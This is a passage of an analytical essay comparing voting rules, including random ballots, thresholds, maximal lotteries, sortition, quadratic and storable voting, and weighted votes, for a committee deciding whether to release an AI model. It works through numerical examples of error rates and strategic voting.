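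The rule's defenders themselves set its more serious limits. Saunders thinks the random ballot suits conflicts of interest in which no option is objectively terrible, but not purely factual disputes. He expects it to work best when the stakes are fairly small and people trust one another, as when friends choose a restaurant. He thinks majority rule may well be better if majorities shift from issue to issue.

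Amar would not use a lottery to choose a governor, because one eccentric in an assembly of fifty does little harm but an eccentric governor could paralyse a state. He also rejects it for votes on individual bills, since the losers could submit the same proposal again the next day. A vote on releasing a model has both problems, because one drawn ballot can do great harm and the developer can repeat the request.

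### What the draw does to the committee's evidence

With only two options and fixed preferences, majority rule and higher thresholds are already strategyproof, so drawing a ballot at random does not make members vote more honestly. When members are trying to find out whether a model is safe, a random draw also discards most of their information, because only one ballot counts. The table shows the results for the seven-member example, with a cost ratio of 20.

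| Rule | Chance of holding a safe model | Chance of releasing an unsafe one | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot, members report their evidence | 30% | 30% | 3.15 |
| Four votes of seven, members report their evidence | 12.6% | 12.6% | 1.32 |
| Random ballot, members vote strategically | 100% | 0% | 0.50 |
| Six votes of seven | 67.1% | 0.4% | 0.37 |
| Random ballot, members share all evidence first | 67.1% | 0.4% | 0.37 |

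If members simply report their evidence, drawing a ballot at random gives the same expected loss as letting one member decide alone, because only the drawn ballot counts. Adding members of the same accuracy would not reduce that loss. A simple majority would do much better, even if the two mistakes were equally bad.

A strategic member can infer something about her colleagues' evidence from being pivotal under a threshold, but she learns nothing about it from having her ballot drawn. She therefore votes as if she were deciding alone. At a cost ratio of 20, this means voting to hold even after clean tests, so the committee never releases anything.

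A member's best vote doesn't depend on what she expects the others to do, so this is the only equilibrium. Clean tests would change her vote only if she were right more than 95 per cent of the time.

Saunders expects a random ballot to make people vote more responsibly, and he cites John Stuart Mill's advice to vote as if the whole decision depended on you. The strategic members do this. It prevents the wrongful releases that cautious people would worry about most, but seven people who each vote as if they were alone can't benefit from combining their judgements. The advice suits questions that any one member's judgement is good enough to decide.

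If the members share their test results first, they all want the same decision, as they did after the straw poll, so it doesn't matter whose ballot the chair draws. The discussion, not the draw, lowers the expected loss to 0.37. The draw also doesn't make members honest in the discussion. A member who worries less than her colleagues about a wrongful release still has a reason to hide a warning, because a false report can change six other ballots.

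The random ballot does better than simple majority in one comparison, where three members always vote for release and the other four honestly report their evidence. The expected loss is 7.60 under simple majority, where the three need only one mistaken colleague to win, and 6.09 under the random ballot. A threshold of six would reduce it to 1.01. The random ballot limits what a large bloc can do, but it gives each member of the bloc a chance to release the model alone, which a high threshold does not.

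### Repeated draws and a release that can't be undone

An option with 10 per cent support will probably lose any one draw. Over ten draws, the chance that it wins at least once is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65 per cent. If the draws concern ten separate and reversible decisions, defenders of lottery voting want this result, since a tenth of the group gets its way about a tenth of the time.

The outcome is quite different if all ten draws concern the same model. Suppose six members want to keep the model's weights private and one wants to publish them. A decision to keep them private lasts only until the next draw, but publication is permanent. The table shows the chance that the committee has published the weights after a given number of draws, if nobody changes her mind.

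| Number of draws | Chance that the weights are public |
|---|---|
| 1 | 14% |
| 5 | 54% |
| 10 | 79% |
| 20 | 95% |

If only one of seven members favors publication and the company can ask for a new draw every month, publication takes seven months on average. That member almost certainly gets her way eventually, and the other six can only delay it. The proportional chances that make the rule seem fair apply only to a single draw.

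Majority rule has a similar problem, because a committee that votes again after new tests may make a new mistake. If a committee voted ten times on an unsafe model, each time after fresh, independent tests, it would release the model at least once with probability 74 per cent under a simple majority and about 4 per cent under a six-vote threshold. But if nobody's evidence or opinion has changed, a second majority vote gives the same result as the first, while a second draw can give a different one.

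Saunders recognises that a defeated group might immediately propose the same policy again. He suggests protecting each decision for a period that members would set in a separate vote, held alongside the main one. Since nobody knows who will win, each member has to weigh the risk of being stuck with a policy she dislikes against the protection she would want for her own.

That balance disappears when one outcome is permanent. Members who want to publish the weights don't need a protection period, because publication can't be undone. They would vote for the shortest period possible, since it could protect only a decision to hold, while members who want to hold would vote for the longest. Even if the committee settled on a full year, a single supporter of publication would have a 54 per cent chance of getting the weights published within five draws.

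The committee could instead allow only one draw per model. Amar thinks a ban on reconsidering bills would be a mistake, because circumstances change, and hard to enforce, because someone must decide how much a bill has to change before it counts as new. Similarly, a one-draw limit would block a rejected model even if later tests showed it to be safe, and the developer could retrain the model slightly and call it a new one. The first draw would also still have a 14 per cent chance of leading to publication.

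### Drawing only for a hold

A committee could use the lottery in the other direction, to give a cautious minority a chance of stopping a release that the majority wants. The release would first need the usual number of votes. If it got them, the chair would draw one of the ballots and hold the model if it was a vote against release. After a five-to-two vote for release, for example, the two opponents would have a 29 per cent chance of stopping it.

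This removes the worst feature of the random ballot, because a single member who favours release can no longer get a model released alone. The committee releases only models that would have passed the ordinary vote, no matter how many draws there are. The rule is still strategyproof if preferences are fixed, since a vote for release can never make release less likely.

But repeated draws soon weaken the minority's protection. If the developer can ask for another draw after each hold, a model with five supporters is approved within three draws 98 per cent of the time, and one with four supporters 92 per cent of the time. The minority therefore gets only a short delay, unless a hold decided by lot lasts until there is new evidence.

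Suppose it does last and no new evidence arrives. The next table shows the expected loss in the seven-member example with and without the extra draw, assuming members vote honestly.

| Votes needed | Without the draw | With the draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 7 | 1.32 | 0.94 |
| 5 of 7 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 6 of 7 | 0.37 | 0.39 |
| 7 of 7 | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The draw helps a committee whose threshold is too low, though raising the threshold would help far more. With a threshold of six votes, the draw is slightly harmful because it stops one in seven of the releases that pass by six to one, even though the evidence for those releases is good enough, at odds of 69 to 1. The draw has no effect after a unanimous vote.

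A draw of this kind makes more sense when members disagree about interests and a permanent minority would otherwise never obtain a hold. It works best if both outcomes are temporary. Suppose a model is available only through an API, and a committee of seven draws a ballot each month to decide whether access continues. A single opponent would then suspend access about one month in seven. Defenders of lotteries want this kind of turn-taking, although customers who rely on the model might reasonably prefer a steadier rule.

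## Limited uses of chance

A random ballot gives every option with a supporter some chance of winning, including the option to publish a model's weights. Other rules use chance more sparingly. Some draw a ballot only if members refuse to confirm a vote, some only if no option beats all the others, and some use the draw to choose who decides.

### Random checks on a majority vote

Majority rule between two options is strategyproof but can still produce a result that most members dislike. Suppose four of the seven members prefer release, but a rumour spreads that everyone will vote to hold, and all seven do. No member could have changed the result alone, so none had a reason to vote differently.

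Kirneva and Nuñez (2023), in *Legitimacy of collective decisions*, propose a rule that removes such outcomes. In *Designing binary social decisions*, a workshop version of the work, they call it majority voting with random checks. On a committee of seven, it works like this:

1. Everyone votes for release or hold, and the chair announces the count.
2. The chair draws four members by lot. One after another, they say whether they accept the winning option, and the first yes makes it final.
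3. If all four say no, the chair draws one of the seven original ballots and carries it out.

The lottery can't overturn a real majority. If at least four of the seven members prefer the winning option, at most three would reject it, so any group of four includes someone who will accept it.

If the wrong option has won, however, the four members drawn may all prefer the other one. In the rumour example, four members prefer release. If only one of them votes for it, hold wins by six votes to one. The chair then has a 1 in 35 chance of drawing exactly the four who prefer release. If that happens, all four say no, and the chair has a 1 in 7 chance of drawing her ballot. Her honest vote raises the chance of release from zero to 1 in 245, so she is better off casting it. The other three can reason in the same way, and once all four vote for release, it wins outright. Kirneva and Nuñez prove that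 the majority's preferred option wins in every equilibrium, even if members know only their own preferences. Because the prospect of the lottery keeps votes honest, the lottery is never held.

In theory, a gain of 0.4 percentage points is enough to motivate a member, but she may not bother if she expects the chair to resent her vote. Kirneva and Nuñez leave the question of how much the rule improves on ordinary voting to later research.

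The main danger is that members reject a result for some other reason, and the lottery then releases a model that most of them want to hold. This can easily happen if the vote count is itself evidence about the model. In the seven-member example, a vote of four to three for release gives odds of only 2.3 to 1 that the model is safe. All four drawn members would reject the release after seeing that count, or after seeing a vote of five to two. If everyone votes honestly in the first round, a third of all cases end in a lottery, and the expected loss is 0.93. That is lower than the 1.32 of a simple majority without checks but far higher than the 0.37 of a six-vote threshold.

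Kirneva and Nuñez also give a version for higher thresholds. If release needs six of seven votes, the chair draws two members to confirm a release or six to confirm a hold. Two are enough for a release because, if six members really want it, only one can object. In the seven-member example, nobody would want to reject either result after seeing the count, so the lottery never takes place and the loss is 0.37.

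A cautious committee might prefer an automatic hold to a lottery when all the drawn members vote no. But under that rule, a single honest vote for release would change nothing in the rumour example, and the original problem would return.

Kirneva and Nuñez present the rule as an alternative to a quorum, which a minority can break by staying away. In their version with abstentions, the chair draws the four from the whole committee, including those who abstained. The majority's option still wins in every equilibrium, but it may win with very few votes. If most members prefer release, there is an equilibrium in which two vote for it and the other five abstain. A drawn member who also prefers release then confirms the result. A later reviewer would find only two or three people on record as supporting release.

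### Maximal lotteries

With three or more options, a committee can reserve chance for cases where no option beats all the others. It can do this with a maximal lottery, which Germain Kreweras considered in 1965 and Peter Fishburn studied in more detail in 1984. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) defines it using the majority in each head-to-head vote.

Let *m*(*x*, *y*) be the number of members who prefer *x* to *y* minus the number who prefer *y* to *x*. A lottery that gives each option *x* the probability *p*(*x*) is maximal if, for every option *y*,

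Σ *p*(*x*) × *m*(*x*, *y*) ≥ 0.

No option can be expected to beat the lottery in a head-to-head vote. The lottery's probabilities are also an optimal strategy in a game like rock, paper, scissors. Two players each name an option, and the player whose option would win a vote between the two receives points from the other equal to the size of its majority. A player who chooses at random with these probabilities won't lose points on average, whatever the opponent does.

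In the earlier circle, full release (R) beats limited release (L) by three votes, L beats hold (H) by three, and H beats R by one. With three options in a circle, each option's chance is proportional to the majority in the vote between the other two, so R gets 3/7, L gets 1/7 and H gets 3/7. The lottery's expected majority against R is (1/7) × (−3) + (3/7) × 1 = 0, and it is also zero against L and H.

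| Rule | Full release | Limited release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ballot | 43% | 29% | 29% |
| Maximal lottery, honest rankings | 43% | 14% | 43% |
| Maximal lottery, one supporter of R ranks L first | 60% | 20% | 20% |

The last row shows that the rule is not strategyproof. A member who most wants full release can raise its chance from 43 to 60 per cent by ranking it second. Her false ranking reduces R's majority over L from three votes to one, which reduces the chance of a hold, her last choice. But if two of the three supporters of R do this, L beats both other options and wins for certain.

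Gibbard's theorem implies that some manipulation is inevitable, but Brandl and colleagues point out that maximal lotteries resist it when one option beats all the others. In that case, no member can make options she prefers more likely without also risking options she likes less.

In that situation, the rule always chooses the winning option, so a lone member who wants to publish the weights can't get her way through repeated votes, as she could under a random ballot.

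Maximal lotteries have two other useful properties. If two separate committees would accept the same lottery, a joint committee would accept it too. And adding slight variants of one option doesn't change the chances of the others, so a developer can't make a hold less likely by listing five versions of the same release. Brandl and colleagues prove that the maximal lotteries rule is the only one with both properties (in a slightly stronger form) and that no rule that avoids chance has both. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (2026) proves these results again in a slightly different setting.

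The committee would need a draw more often when it had more options to choose from. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters who prefer options close to their own position. One option beat all the others 98 per cent of the time when there were three options, but only 59 per cent when there were fifty.

In the example, the draw leads to full release 43 per cent of the time, although four of the seven members would rather hold the model. Brandl and colleagues accept that many people would object to lotteries in high-stakes elections, and they think the rule suits frequent, minor choices such as where colleagues have lunch. A vote on publishing weights is a single, high-stakes decision, which makes it very different from those choices.

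### Bargaining under the threat of a lottery

Chance can also give a majority a reason to compromise. In 2009, the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a "moral parliament" for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. She imagines that each theory has delegates in proportion to how likely she thinks it is to be true. The delegates bargain and then vote on what she should do.

Under majority rule, a theory with 51 per cent of the delegates in a moral parliament would win every vote and never need to bargain. Toby Newberry and Toby Ord, who developed the idea in 2021, discuss proportional chances voting, in which an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. It works like a random ballot, except that the delegates can trade votes first. In Bostrom's version, the delegates bargain as if a lottery will decide, but the person then carries out whichever option has the most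 votes.

This might help the three members who want full release and the four who want a hold in the earlier example. Each values her favourite at 1 and limited release at 0.8, so all seven prefer limited release to a draw, which is worth 0.43 to the first group and 0.57 to the second. If they bargained as if a draw were coming, limited release would get every vote.

But a charter can't stipulate what committee members believe, as a person can with imaginary delegates. Real members would know that no lottery was coming. Hold would win by four votes to three, so its supporters would have no reason to give anything up. They would accept limited release only if they thought there was at least a 47 per cent chance that the draw was real.

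In 2012, Jobst Heitzig and Forest Simmons designed a rule that uses a credible threat of a lottery to encourage consensus. Each member fills in a consensus ballot and a fallback ballot. If all the consensus ballots name the same option, it wins. Otherwise, the chair draws one fallback ballot at random, and the option it names wins.

A member of this group can't gain by secretly breaking an agreement on limited release, though she could under a plain random ballot. Breaking it would trigger the draw, and she would give up a guaranteed 0.8 for something worth less to her. According to Kirneva and Nuñez, Tilman Börgers and Doug Smith also showed in 2014 that a single round of voting can produce results everyone prefers to those of a random ballot.

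Each side's bargaining power depends on its size. If six members wanted a hold and one wanted full release, the six would have an 86 per cent chance of winning the draw, so they would refuse a compromise worth 0.8 to them.

The rule's weakness is that any member can force the draw. Suppose one of the three supporters of full release values limited release at only 0.3. She will refuse the compromise because the draw is worth 0.43 to her, and the committee then faces a 43 per cent chance of a full release that four members oppose.

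### Excluding options before the draw

A committee can limit this danger by first deciding which options the chair may draw. In a safety vote, members consider each option separately and keep only those that get enough votes, except that a hold always stays in. If the threshold is six of seven, any later draw can select only a hold or a release that at least six members judged safe enough. In the seven-member example, an unsafe model passes such a vote 0.4 per cent of the time, and the draw can't increase that risk.

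Sometimes the safety vote makes the draw unnecessary. In the circle of majorities, three members prefer full release to a hold, and five prefer limited release to a hold. If an option needs five votes to stay in, full release drops out and limited release beats a hold by five votes to two.

Excluding an option also changes the bargaining. Suppose the committee in the consensus example excludes full release. The three members who support full release will now write "limited release" on their fallback ballots, so the four who want a hold value the draw at 4/7 × 1 + 3/7 × 0.8 = 0.91. That is more than the 0.8 they get from a certain limited release, which they were willing to accept when a draw might have led to full release. They now refuse it, and the committee ends up with a 57 per cent chance of a hold.

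These four members therefore have a reason to call full release unsafe even if their tests suggest otherwise, and with a threshold of six, any two of them can exclude it. The same would be true before a plain random ballot, so the two steps together aren't strategyproof even though the draw alone is. A separate panel with no stake in the draw would be better for the safety vote.

### Choosing members by lot

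Chance can also decide who sits on a committee. Conti and Seele (2023), in *The contested role of AI ethics boards in smart societies*, argue that some companies' ethics boards and guidelines have been a façade. They propose choosing board members through "qualified informed lotteries". Their model combines selection by lot with the methods of a citizens' assembly, in which randomly chosen people hear from experts, discuss an issue and make recommendations. Conti and Seele expect this to reduce lobbying and the industry's influence over the boards. DemocracyNext, an organisation that promotes citizens' assemblies, also argues for random selection in AI governance, but its page on the subject lists no active project.

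Choosing committee members by lot can make lobbying less effective, but the protection depends on the voting rule. Suppose a developer has won over four of 21 qualified candidates. If those four sit on a committee of seven, they can pass a release by simple majority. If the seven members are drawn by lot from the 21, the chance that all four are chosen is only 0.6 per cent. But if a rival company had won over four candidates and needed only one veto to block the release, it would have an 83 per cent chance of getting at least one of them onto the committee.

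A company could also wait for the draw and then try to influence the people chosen. In *How to Implement Shareholder Democracy*, Hart, Landemore and Zingales (2026) consider this problem for assemblies of 150 randomly drawn investors, which would advise large index funds on how to vote on social and environmental issues. They note that members can stay anonymous until their work is finished. They take the risk of capture seriously, since members may have real power without facing an election, but argue that the assemblies should be compared with existing advisers, whom companies also influence.

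The other common objection is that randomly chosen people lack expertise. Hart and colleagues reply that an assembly should settle questions of value, with experts "on tap, and not on top". But a release decision also involves technical questions, such as whether a model can carry out a cyberattack. If seven members of the public were each right about that only 60 per cent of the time, even a unanimous vote would not justify a release at a cost ratio of 20.

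How much worse a wrongful release is than a wrongful hold is a value judgment, so an assembly could set this ratio and experts could vote under the threshold that follows from it. The ratio wouldn't need to be precise, since the best threshold changes only slowly with it. Setting it would still give the assembly more power than most have had, since *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?* finds that the vast majority only feed into decisions that others make.

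Drawing members by lot also makes no use of what people know about the candidates. *Study of Nash Equilibria in Blockchain Voting Systems* (Benhaim, 2022) compares ways of choosing the committees that certify entries on a blockchain, a shared record with no central keeper. A committee fails if more than a third of its members are dishonest. To be equally secure, a committee drawn by lot has to be much larger than one elected by voters who know something about the candidates.

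But those voters all want honest members. A developer that appoints its own overseers can use what it knows about the candidates to pick lenient ones. A lottery is therefore most attractive when nobody trustworthy is available to choose the members.

If people elect the committee, the best election method depends on how the committee will make decisions. Skowron (2016), in *What Do We Elect Committees For?*, models voters who care about the committee's decisions, where those decisions have no right answer. In the simplest case, each voter cares about one issue.

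- If the committee will decide by random ballot, the seats should go to the candidates with the highest total scores, since each member has an equal chance of deciding alone.
- If it will decide by majority, the best committee is the one for which the most voters agree with at least half of the members.
- If it must be unanimous, methods that give as many groups as possible a representative are particularly suitable.

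In one of Skowron's examples, six voters elect a committee of three. The best committee satisfies five of them if it decides by majority, but only four on average if it uses a random ballot. With a different set of preferences, the random ballot does better, satisfying 2⅔ voters on average, compared with two under majority rule. Majority rule did better overall in Skowron's simulations.

Unanimity is poorly suited to a small committee drawn by lot, because a veto protects a group only if one of its members has a seat. A group that makes up 5 per cent of the population has a 30 per cent chance of getting a seat on a committee of seven, compared with more than 99 per cent on an assembly of 100. A small committee could reserve seats for the groups most at risk and fill them by lot from within each group.

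Such quotas can leave some volunteers with almost no chance of selection. The methods in *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* spread the chances more fairly, and organisers in Michigan used them to run a live lottery in which participants could see how likely each person was to be chosen. An AI company that runs its own draw has good reason to do the same, because outsiders might otherwise suspect it of rigging the result.

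### When a small panel decides for the committee

A committee can also keep its members and draw a few of them for each case, as Meta's Oversight Board does with its panels of five. This saves time, but a panel may disagree with the full committee.

Suppose three of the seven members favour release and four favour a hold, and a randomly drawn panel of three decides by majority. There are 35 possible panels. Twelve include exactly two of the members who favour release, and one includes all three, so the panel releases the model in 13 cases out of 35, or 37 per cent of the time.

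| Who votes | Votes needed for release | Chance of release |
|---|---|---|
| All seven members | 4 | 0% |
| Random panel of five | 3 | 29% |
| Random panel of three | 2 | 37% |
| Random panel of five | 4 | 0% |
| Random panel of three | 3 | 3% |

Larger groups have the same problem when opinion is closely divided. Hart and colleagues calculate that a position with 49 per cent support among investors would win a majority in a random assembly of 100 people 38 per cent of the time. Requiring 60 per cent of the votes reduces this to about 1 per cent. They acknowledge that their calculation leaves out the opposite mistake, in which the assembly fails to adopt something most investors want.

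A developer could exploit the variation between panels. If it submitted three slightly different versions of the model and each went to a new panel of three, at least one version would be released 75 per cent of the time. Sending every version to the same panel would prevent this.

As a different safeguard, the Oversight Board lets a majority of the full board send a case to a new panel. If the four committee members who favour a hold always used this power, no panel could release the model against their wishes, and the committee would need an average of 1.6 panels per case. The review would have to happen before the release.

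When members share an aim and differ only in their evidence, a small panel has less evidence than the full committee. At a cost ratio of 20, even a unanimous panel of three can't justify a release, because the odds that the model is safe would be only 12.7 to 1. A panel of five could approve a release only unanimously, and its expected loss would be 0.44, compared with 0.37 for the full committee under a six-vote threshold. A charter could let panels hold a model on their own but leave releases to the full committee, which could also reverse a panel's mistaken hold.

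## Giving more weight to members with more at stake

Suppose the seven members disagree because their interests conflict, not because they read the evidence differently. A release is worth $20,000 to each of four members and would cost each of the other three $100,000. Under simple majority, the four approve the release and the group suffers a net loss of $220,000. A random ballot would give the three a 43 per cent chance of a hold, but neither rule takes the size of their losses into account.

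A higher threshold doesn't solve the problem. Requiring six votes would block this release, but it would also block one that was worth $100,000 to each of five members and cost the other two $1,000 each.

### Votes in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, argue that people's power over a decision should be proportional to their stakes in it. On this view, equal votes are right only when stakes are roughly equal, as in a national election. They argue that letting people who are barely affected overrule those with a great deal to lose, as equal votes can, shows the latter little respect. They also argue from autonomy that a decision affecting only one person should be hers, and that by extension people should have more say in decisions that affect them more.

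Their third argument is a theorem about majority votes between two options, *x* and *y*. Let *I*(*x*) measure how well a member's interests fare under *x*, and let *f* be a function that can give extra importance to the interests of people who are badly off. Each member gets a number of votes equal to

|*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|,

which is the size of the difference the decision makes to her. If everyone votes for her own interests, the option with more votes is always the one with the higher total of *f*(*I*). The reason is simple: the votes for an option add up what its supporters gain, and the votes against it add up what its opponents lose. In the example, with *f* leaving the amounts unchanged and one vote per $1,000, release loses by 300 votes to 80.

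Such weights also remove the circular majorities described earlier, in which every option lost to another. Suppose the same seven members value the options as follows:

| Members | Full release | Limited release | Hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three, each | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| Two, each | 0 | 10 | 6 |
| Two, each | 4 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 38 | 44 | 32 |

Limited release now beats full release by 20 votes to 14 and a hold by 32 to 20, while full release beats a hold by 30 to 24. The results cannot form a circle because each one follows the totals. But the weights have to change with each pair of options. The first three members, for example, each have two votes between full and limited release and ten between full release and a hold.

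Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that a committee can know roughly how much a member has at stake without knowing which option would be better for that member, so it still needs a vote. They add that once the weights are fixed, members have no more reason to vote dishonestly than under simple majority.

The problem arises earlier, when someone has to set the weights. If the committee asks members how much they stand to lose, each has a reason to name the highest figure allowed, and everyone ends up with equal votes again. Brighouse and Fleurbaey would not rely on such claims, because they don't think strong feelings about an issue are enough. They would use a theory of justice to decide what counts as a stake, and would count human flourishing rather than narrow financial interest. That would stop a developer from claiming most of the votes because it expects the most revenue, but members would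 have to agree on a theory of justice before they could vote on a model.

The principle would also have an awkward consequence for AI committees, since an independent expert with nothing to gain or lose would get no vote, while a member with a serious conflict of interest might get several. Brighouse and Fleurbaey accept that better-informed members may deserve more votes when everyone has the same interests, which is the case for weighting votes by accuracy. When interests differ, they want experts to influence the decision by persuading others. Angell and Huseby, in *The All Affected Principle*, agree that votes should be weighted but argue that this criterion faces serious objections, and defend a rival one.

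### Votes at a rising price

If only the members themselves know how much they have at stake, a voting rule can make it costly to exaggerate. Under quadratic voting, members buy votes, and the price of *v* votes is proportional to *v*². *Quadratic Voting* (Lalley and Weyl, 2018) proposes paying in "voice credits", but the logic is easiest to see with money.

Suppose *v* votes cost a member *v*² × $1,000. The first vote then costs $1,000, the second $3,000 and the third $5,000, and each further vote costs $2,000 more than the one before. Suppose also that every member thinks an extra vote has a 10 per cent chance of changing the outcome. An extra vote is worth $2,000 to a member with $20,000 at stake, so she buys only one. It is worth $10,000 to a member with $100,000 at stake, so she buys five, because the fifth costs $9,000 and the sixth would cost $11,000. If the four supporters of release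 each have $20,000 at stake and the three opponents each have $100,000, the opponents win by 15 votes to four and the committee holds the model back.

In general, a member buys votes until the cost of one more, roughly 2*v*, equals the chance that it changes the outcome multiplied by her stake. The number she buys is therefore proportional to her stake. Only a quadratic price has this property. At a flat price of $5,000 per vote, the members with $20,000 at stake would buy none, and the others would buy as many as they could afford. If the price rose with the cube of the number of votes, a member with nine times the stake would buy only three times as many.

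The argument holds only if everyone thinks each extra vote has the same chance of changing the outcome, no matter who buys it or how many she already has. That is plausible in a large electorate of strangers, but seven people who know one another's stakes can see that a result of 15 to four won't be close. Each opponent could save $25,000 by buying nothing, because the other two would still win by ten votes to four. If all three do this, the model is released. No other set of purchases would last either if everyone knew it in advance, because members on the losing side would be wasting their money and those on the winning side would be buying more votes than they need.

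Collusion is another problem. According to *The Robustness of Quadratic Voting* (Weyl, 2015), a group of *M* people who act together buys *M* times as many votes as its members would buy separately, because each member now counts the benefit to the others. If the four supporters collude, an extra vote is worth $8,000 to the group, so each buys four votes instead of one. They then win by 16 votes to 15, and the committee makes the same mistake as under majority rule.

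Weyl estimates that between three and seven colluders could be enough to cause serious inefficiency even in a California-wide referendum, if nobody else expected it. He argues that the risk is smaller in practice, because colluders have reasons to cheat on one another and other voters would react. Allowing for cheating, a California conspiracy might need nearly 100 people, which would be hard to hide. A committee of seven lacks this protection, because four members can easily reach an agreement in private. Weyl says he has not proved his results rigorously. He is at least 90 per cent confident in those he labels claims and about 75 per cent in those he labels conjectures.

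The drawback of paying for votes with money is that $25,000 means little to a large developer and a great deal to most of the people a model might harm. Voice credits avoid this problem, but members have a reason to save them only if they can use them for something else. If the only decision were a single release vote, every member would use all their credits on it.

### Saving votes for later

A committee that meets regularly can let members abstain on one decision and use the saved vote on a later one, as Casella (2002) proposes in *Storable Votes*. She had in mind the European Central Bank's Governing Council, which meets every month to decide on interest rates. Saving votes doesn't always help, but her analysis suggests that members gain on average if the committee is large enough, if their preferences are not too polarised, or if they have enough decisions ahead of them.

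*An experimental study of storable votes* (Casella, Gelman and Palfrey, 2006) tested a version with 182 students in groups of two, three or six. Each group made two or three yes-or-no decisions in a row. Every student had one regular vote per decision, plus as many bonus votes as there were decisions, to use whenever she liked. A computer drew each student's stake in each proposal at random between −100 and 100, with a negative stake meaning that she gained if the proposal failed. She saw her stake in the current proposal but not her later ones or anyone else's. If the vote went her way, she earned the absolute value of her stake.

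The researchers measured success on a scale where 100 means the side with more at stake always wins and zero means a coin toss settles every disagreement. The table shows theoretical predictions for three decisions. The last column assumes members agree in advance on the best way to spread their votes.

| Group size | Storable votes | One vote per decision | Storable votes, coordinated |
|---|---|---|---|
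| 2 | 52.6 | 0 | 58.2 |
| 3 | 80.7 | 85.7 | 89.3 |
| 6 | 86.1 | 80.8 | 91.1 |
| 7 | 86.3 | 88.6 | 92.3 |

Actual results followed the predictions for storable votes almost perfectly. This surprised the researchers, because the students did not calculate the equilibrium. Nearly all of them used more votes when they cared more, with a few errors, and this was enough to bring the results close to the predictions.

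For a committee of seven, however, storable votes are predicted to do slightly worse than ordinary majority rule unless members coordinate. The predicted gains are for groups of two, four and six. With one vote each, these even-numbered groups often tie, unlike odd-numbered ones, and bonus votes can break the tie in favour of the side that cares more.

The predictions also assume that stakes are random and independent, so they don't cover a minority that is always on the losing side. In *Minorities and Storable Votes*, Casella, Palfrey and Riezman (2005) find that the system can give minorities more power without making the group as a whole worse off. Suppose the seven members vote on three models in a year, with three bonus votes each. Four members want to release all three models, and the other three strongly want to stop the last one. If the four spread their bonus votes evenly, they have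 eight votes on each model. If the other three save all their bonus votes for the last model, they stop it by 12 votes to eight.

This works only if the majority doesn't anticipate it. Otherwise, the four members of the majority can win the first two votes four to three without using any bonus votes, then use them all on the last model and win 16 to 12. Members who have worked together for years would probably know which model their colleagues were saving their votes for.

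A developer could also exploit the timing by submitting two alarming but unimportant models first, so that opponents used up their bonus votes before the model that mattered arrived. A laboratory test in Casella (2008), *Storable Votes and Agenda Order Control*, offers some reassurance. Each member had a single bonus vote, and a chair chose the order of proposals. Members mostly used the vote on the proposal they cared about most, and the chair's control over the order made practically no difference. But the participants knew the whole list of proposals in advance, and members of an AI committee usually won't.

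A member who cares only about publishing one model's weights could also save votes for years to push that release through. Counting saved votes only towards a hold would prevent this. Drawing a random ballot only for a hold is safer for the same reason.

### Linking many decisions

Matthew Jackson and Hugo Sonnenschein extended the idea in 2007. In their scheme, a member reports how much she cares about each of a long series of decisions, but her reports have to match the pattern expected of someone like her. If members typically have high stakes in one decision out of five, each may claim a high stake in at most four decisions out of twenty. A false claim leaves her with one fewer for the decisions she does care about, so she does best to claim high stakes only where she has them. Casella and colleagues note that these rules are more complex than storable votes but approach full efficiency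 as the number of decisions grows.

If a high-stakes vote counted five times as much as an ordinary one, the three opponents in the first example would win by 15 votes to four. But someone has to know the right quota of high-stakes votes, and over only twenty decisions even the right quota will often not match a member's needs. If each decision independently has a one-in-five chance of being high-stakes for her, she will have more than a quota of four covers 37 per cent of the time, and will have to understate at least one. The mismatch becomes relatively small over hundreds of decisions, but few developers will submit hundreds of frontier models to a committee. The quota is also the same for every member, so it can't help someone whose stakes are always higher than everyone else's.

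### What rankings leave out

Most voting rules record only which option a member prefers, not how strongly she prefers it. Researchers call the worst-case loss from this missing information "distortion". *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2024) defines it as the total welfare from the best option divided by the total welfare from the rule's choice, in the worst case consistent with the members' rankings. Suppose each of the seven members divides one point of value between release and hold. Four barely prefer release, at about half a point each way, and three give their whole point to a hold. Release is worth two points in total and a hold is worth five, so simple majority, which chooses release, has a distortion of 2.5 with this vote. A random ballot has a distortion of only about 1.5, because it sometimes chooses the hold. Lotteries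 also do better when there are more options. The lowest possible distortion grows with the square of the number of options for rules without chance, but only with its square root for lotteries. If options and members have positions on a map and a member's loss is her distance from the chosen option, the lowest possible distortion is 3 without chance and somewhere between 2.11 and 2.75 with it. These are worst cases rather than averages, though, and giving each member one point to divide assumes that nobody has more at stake than anyone else. If one member could lose a hundred times as much as another, the distortion could be far higher.

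### Fixed weights and separate chambers

International organisations usually fix voting weights in a treaty, or divide members into groups and require a majority in each, rather than asking members how much they care. Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026) collects examples that might inform a possible joint AI project. It is a rough research note that relies heavily on conversations with language models, so its details need checking before they are used in a charter.

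| Organisation | How it distributes votes | What important decisions require |
|---|---|---|
| International Monetary Fund | Mostly by a formula for the size of each economy | 85% of votes to amend the rules or change quotas |
| ITER, the fusion project | By contribution; the EU has 45% and others about 10% each | Unanimity on many matters, including the budget |
| Intelsat, under its interim agreements | By use of the satellites | The United States plus another 12.5% of votes, or 8.5% after 60 days |
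| Council of the EU | One vote per state | Usually 55% of states with 65% of the population |
| International Seabed Authority's Council | One vote per state, in four chambers | Two-thirds of members and a majority in each chamber |

According to Forethought, weighted voting makes it easier to persuade powerful states to join but puts weaker ones at greater risk of exploitation. The refusal of the Seabed Authority, which regulates deep-sea mining, to adopt weighted voting seems to be why the United States is not a member. Forethought tentatively concludes that weighted voting would be feasible for an AI project among Western allies, since such states have accepted it in organisations to which they contribute a lot of money.

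However, the amount a country has contributed may have little to do with how much it stands to lose. A country that builds no models and contributes nothing could still suffer from a cyberattack that a released model made possible. Weights also go out of date. At the World Bank, voting power follows ownership shares, and the note quotes a complaint that some large shareholders, especially the United States, now have more influence than their current costs justify.

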